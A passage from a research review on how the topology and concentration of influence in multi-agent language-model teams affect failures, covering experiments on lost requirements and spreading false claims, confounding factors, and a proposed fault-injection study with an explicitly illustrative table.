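| Centralised | 3% | 0.2 | 250 | 118 |
| Hierarchical | 19% | 1.2 | 141 | 112 |
| Heterarchical | 9% | 0.5 | 148 | 319 |
| Holonic | 68% | 4.8 | 68 | 93 |

The centralised factories were slow but almost always finished. The holonic ones often stopped making progress, and their low lateness is misleading because it includes only the jobs they completed.

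These results support central authority for this kind of work, but they don't show that more concentration means fewer failures. The heterarchical scheme gives cells more say than the hierarchical one, but its runs ended early half as often. The language model also mattered, since under the holonic scheme 27% of runs ended early with Gemini 3 Flash and more than 90% with GPT-5.4.

The disruptions were events in the factory, such as breakdowns, and the plant agent kept working throughout. The experiment therefore shows how well a hub handles disruptions elsewhere, while the usual worry is that the hub itself will fail. Wang and colleagues didn't measure influence shares. They report that the centralised scheme performs much worse as the scheduling problems become harder.

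### Constraints that disappear when branches merge

A team of agents can also lose a requirement and still produce work that looks finished. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that prepares software for release. One agent passes on the name of a package verified as safe, another names a different package, and a third combines their messages into a valid release file that leaves out the verified package.

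To measure such losses in 232 tasks with four language models, the researchers put a unique string into one agent's message and recorded how far it travelled unchanged through the team. Topology accounted for 7% to 40% of the variation in how far the string travelled, depending on the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, it travelled almost all the way in fully connected teams, 78% of the way in branching trees and 50% of the way in graphs where several branches merge.

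The merging agents seem to cause the losses. At each step, graphs with merging branches lost the string 1.6 to 5 times as often as chains did. An agent that combines several messages tends to drop a requirement that appears in only one of them. A hub faces the same problem when it condenses its neighbours' reports, so a star could plausibly fail this way even when every agent is honest and working.

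The result doesn't carry over to every kind of failure. The researchers also planted false statements, and topology was significantly associated with the spread of those statements for only one of the four models. A graph score that predicted lost requirements might therefore be useless for predicting the spread of errors.

Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for a particular topology, which weakens the comparison. They balanced the tasks by field and difficulty, but tasks written for merging branches could still be harder in other ways. They also didn't check whether teams that lost the string failed their tasks more often, and they leave predictive validity to future work.

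### Other explanations for a correlation

Even if concentrated teams failed more often, concentration might not be the reason. At least five other factors can vary along with it:

- Redundancy: teams without a hub often have spare routes for information. The flat workflow in Zhou and colleagues' experiment withstood lost evidence because it delivered a second copy.
- Group size: the Gini coefficient of effort in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* rose as groups grew. Anything else that goes wrong in large groups would then correlate with the Gini.
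- A stronger model at the hub: Zheng and colleagues' groups answered safety questions far better when their one strong agent was the hub. If designers usually put their best model at the centre, concentrated teams will look reliable because of the model.
- Amount of communication: more links give an error more readers, whoever has the influence.
- Task type: in Kim and colleagues' tests, centralised teams did better than a single agent on financial analysis but worse on planning in Minecraft.

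*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) isolates the effect of communication well. Niu, Shu and Zhao planted a false claim in groups of six copies of Grok 4.3 and gave each agent two, four or five neighbours. The average number of neighbours that accepted the claim directly from the first agent rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and then 1.67, which was one third of its neighbours each time. All the agents in a group had the same number of links, so Freeman centralization stayed at 0 even as the claim spread further.

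In the mathematical model, adding links makes it easier for an error to spread widely if every link carries the same exposure. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, the threshold for this spread does not depend on the number of links.

Statistical controls may not separate the effects of closely related network measures. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) compared 18 topologies and allowed the effect of each network measure to vary with the type of task. Density, decentralisation and path length were so closely related that the researchers had to analyse each separately.

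A relationship found with one kind of agent may not hold for another. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups with shorter paths between agents scored higher in 480 games with one version of the agents (p = 0.003). In 480 games with the default version, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.619). The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two versions differ, but they are a good reason to test a concentration score on more than one version.

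### A proposed test

The design proposed below controls for the other explanations where possible and tests the score on teams not used to develop it.

1. Vary influence while the graph stays fixed. Build several five-agent stars with the same language model and the same limit on messages. Instruct some hubs to rely mostly on their own judgement and others to weigh all five views equally.
2. Vary the graph while redundancy stays fixed. The five-agent chain, tree and star suit this, because they have equally many links and no spare routes but different Freeman scores. Give each piece of evidence to the same number of agents in all three, and use the same number of checks.
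3. Measure influence shares before introducing any fault. Count how often the final answer changes when a sensible alternative replaces each agent's contribution, and correct the count for chance. Then calculate the Herfindahl index and the largest share, and record both.
4. Introduce faults on new tasks. Plant a false statement in a randomly chosen agent in some runs and in the most influential agent in others. In a further set, drop or alter a message on a random link. Run the same tasks without a fault for comparison.
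5. Predict the damage in unseen teams. Fit one formula that uses size, topology and accuracy without faults, and another that also uses the concentration score. Apply both to teams with different models and tasks, and compare their errors.

The replacement in step 3 has to be a sensible alternative. If it were a false statement, the score would already reflect the damage it is supposed to predict.

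Judging by the linear model from the discussion of hub failures, the largest share of influence should predict the damage when the most influential agent goes wrong, but not the average shift from a fault in a random agent. For faults on links, redundancy should matter more than the concentration score.

The invented numbers below show how a concentration score could succeed or fail at predicting losses in four unseen star-shaped teams. All four have the same size, graph and ordinary accuracy, so the formula without the score predicts the same loss for each. The loss is the drop in success rate, in percentage points, after a fault in the most influential agent.

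| Team | Herfindahl index | Predicted loss without the score | Predicted loss with the score | Actual loss if the score works | Actual loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 28 | 12 | 15 | 31 |
| B | 0.33 | 28 | 22 | 19 | 17 |
| C | 0.43 | 28 | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| D | 0.53 | 28 | 45 | 41 | 25 |

If the concentration score predicts failure, adding it to the formula cuts the average prediction error from about 11 points to about 3. If it doesn't, adding it raises the error from 6 points to about 12, because the formula then predicts that team A will be safe and team D will be fragile.

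Four teams would be far too few to test whether the score predicts damage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between the two, researchers would need about 30 teams if the correlation were 0.5 and about 85 if it were 0.3. A study of 60 five-agent teams, with 100 tasks at each stage, would take 42,000 runs to measure the shares and another 24,000 to test the faults. That is a little over twice as many runs as Zhou and colleagues made.

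A useful score would also have to improve on planting faults directly. Measuring the shares of a five-agent team takes seven runs per task, two undisturbed and one with each agent altered. A developer could instead plant a fault in each agent in turn and observe the damage, which takes six runs, including one without a fault. The score would be worth the extra work only if shares measured once predicted damage on new tasks, or from faults the developer hadn't thought to try.
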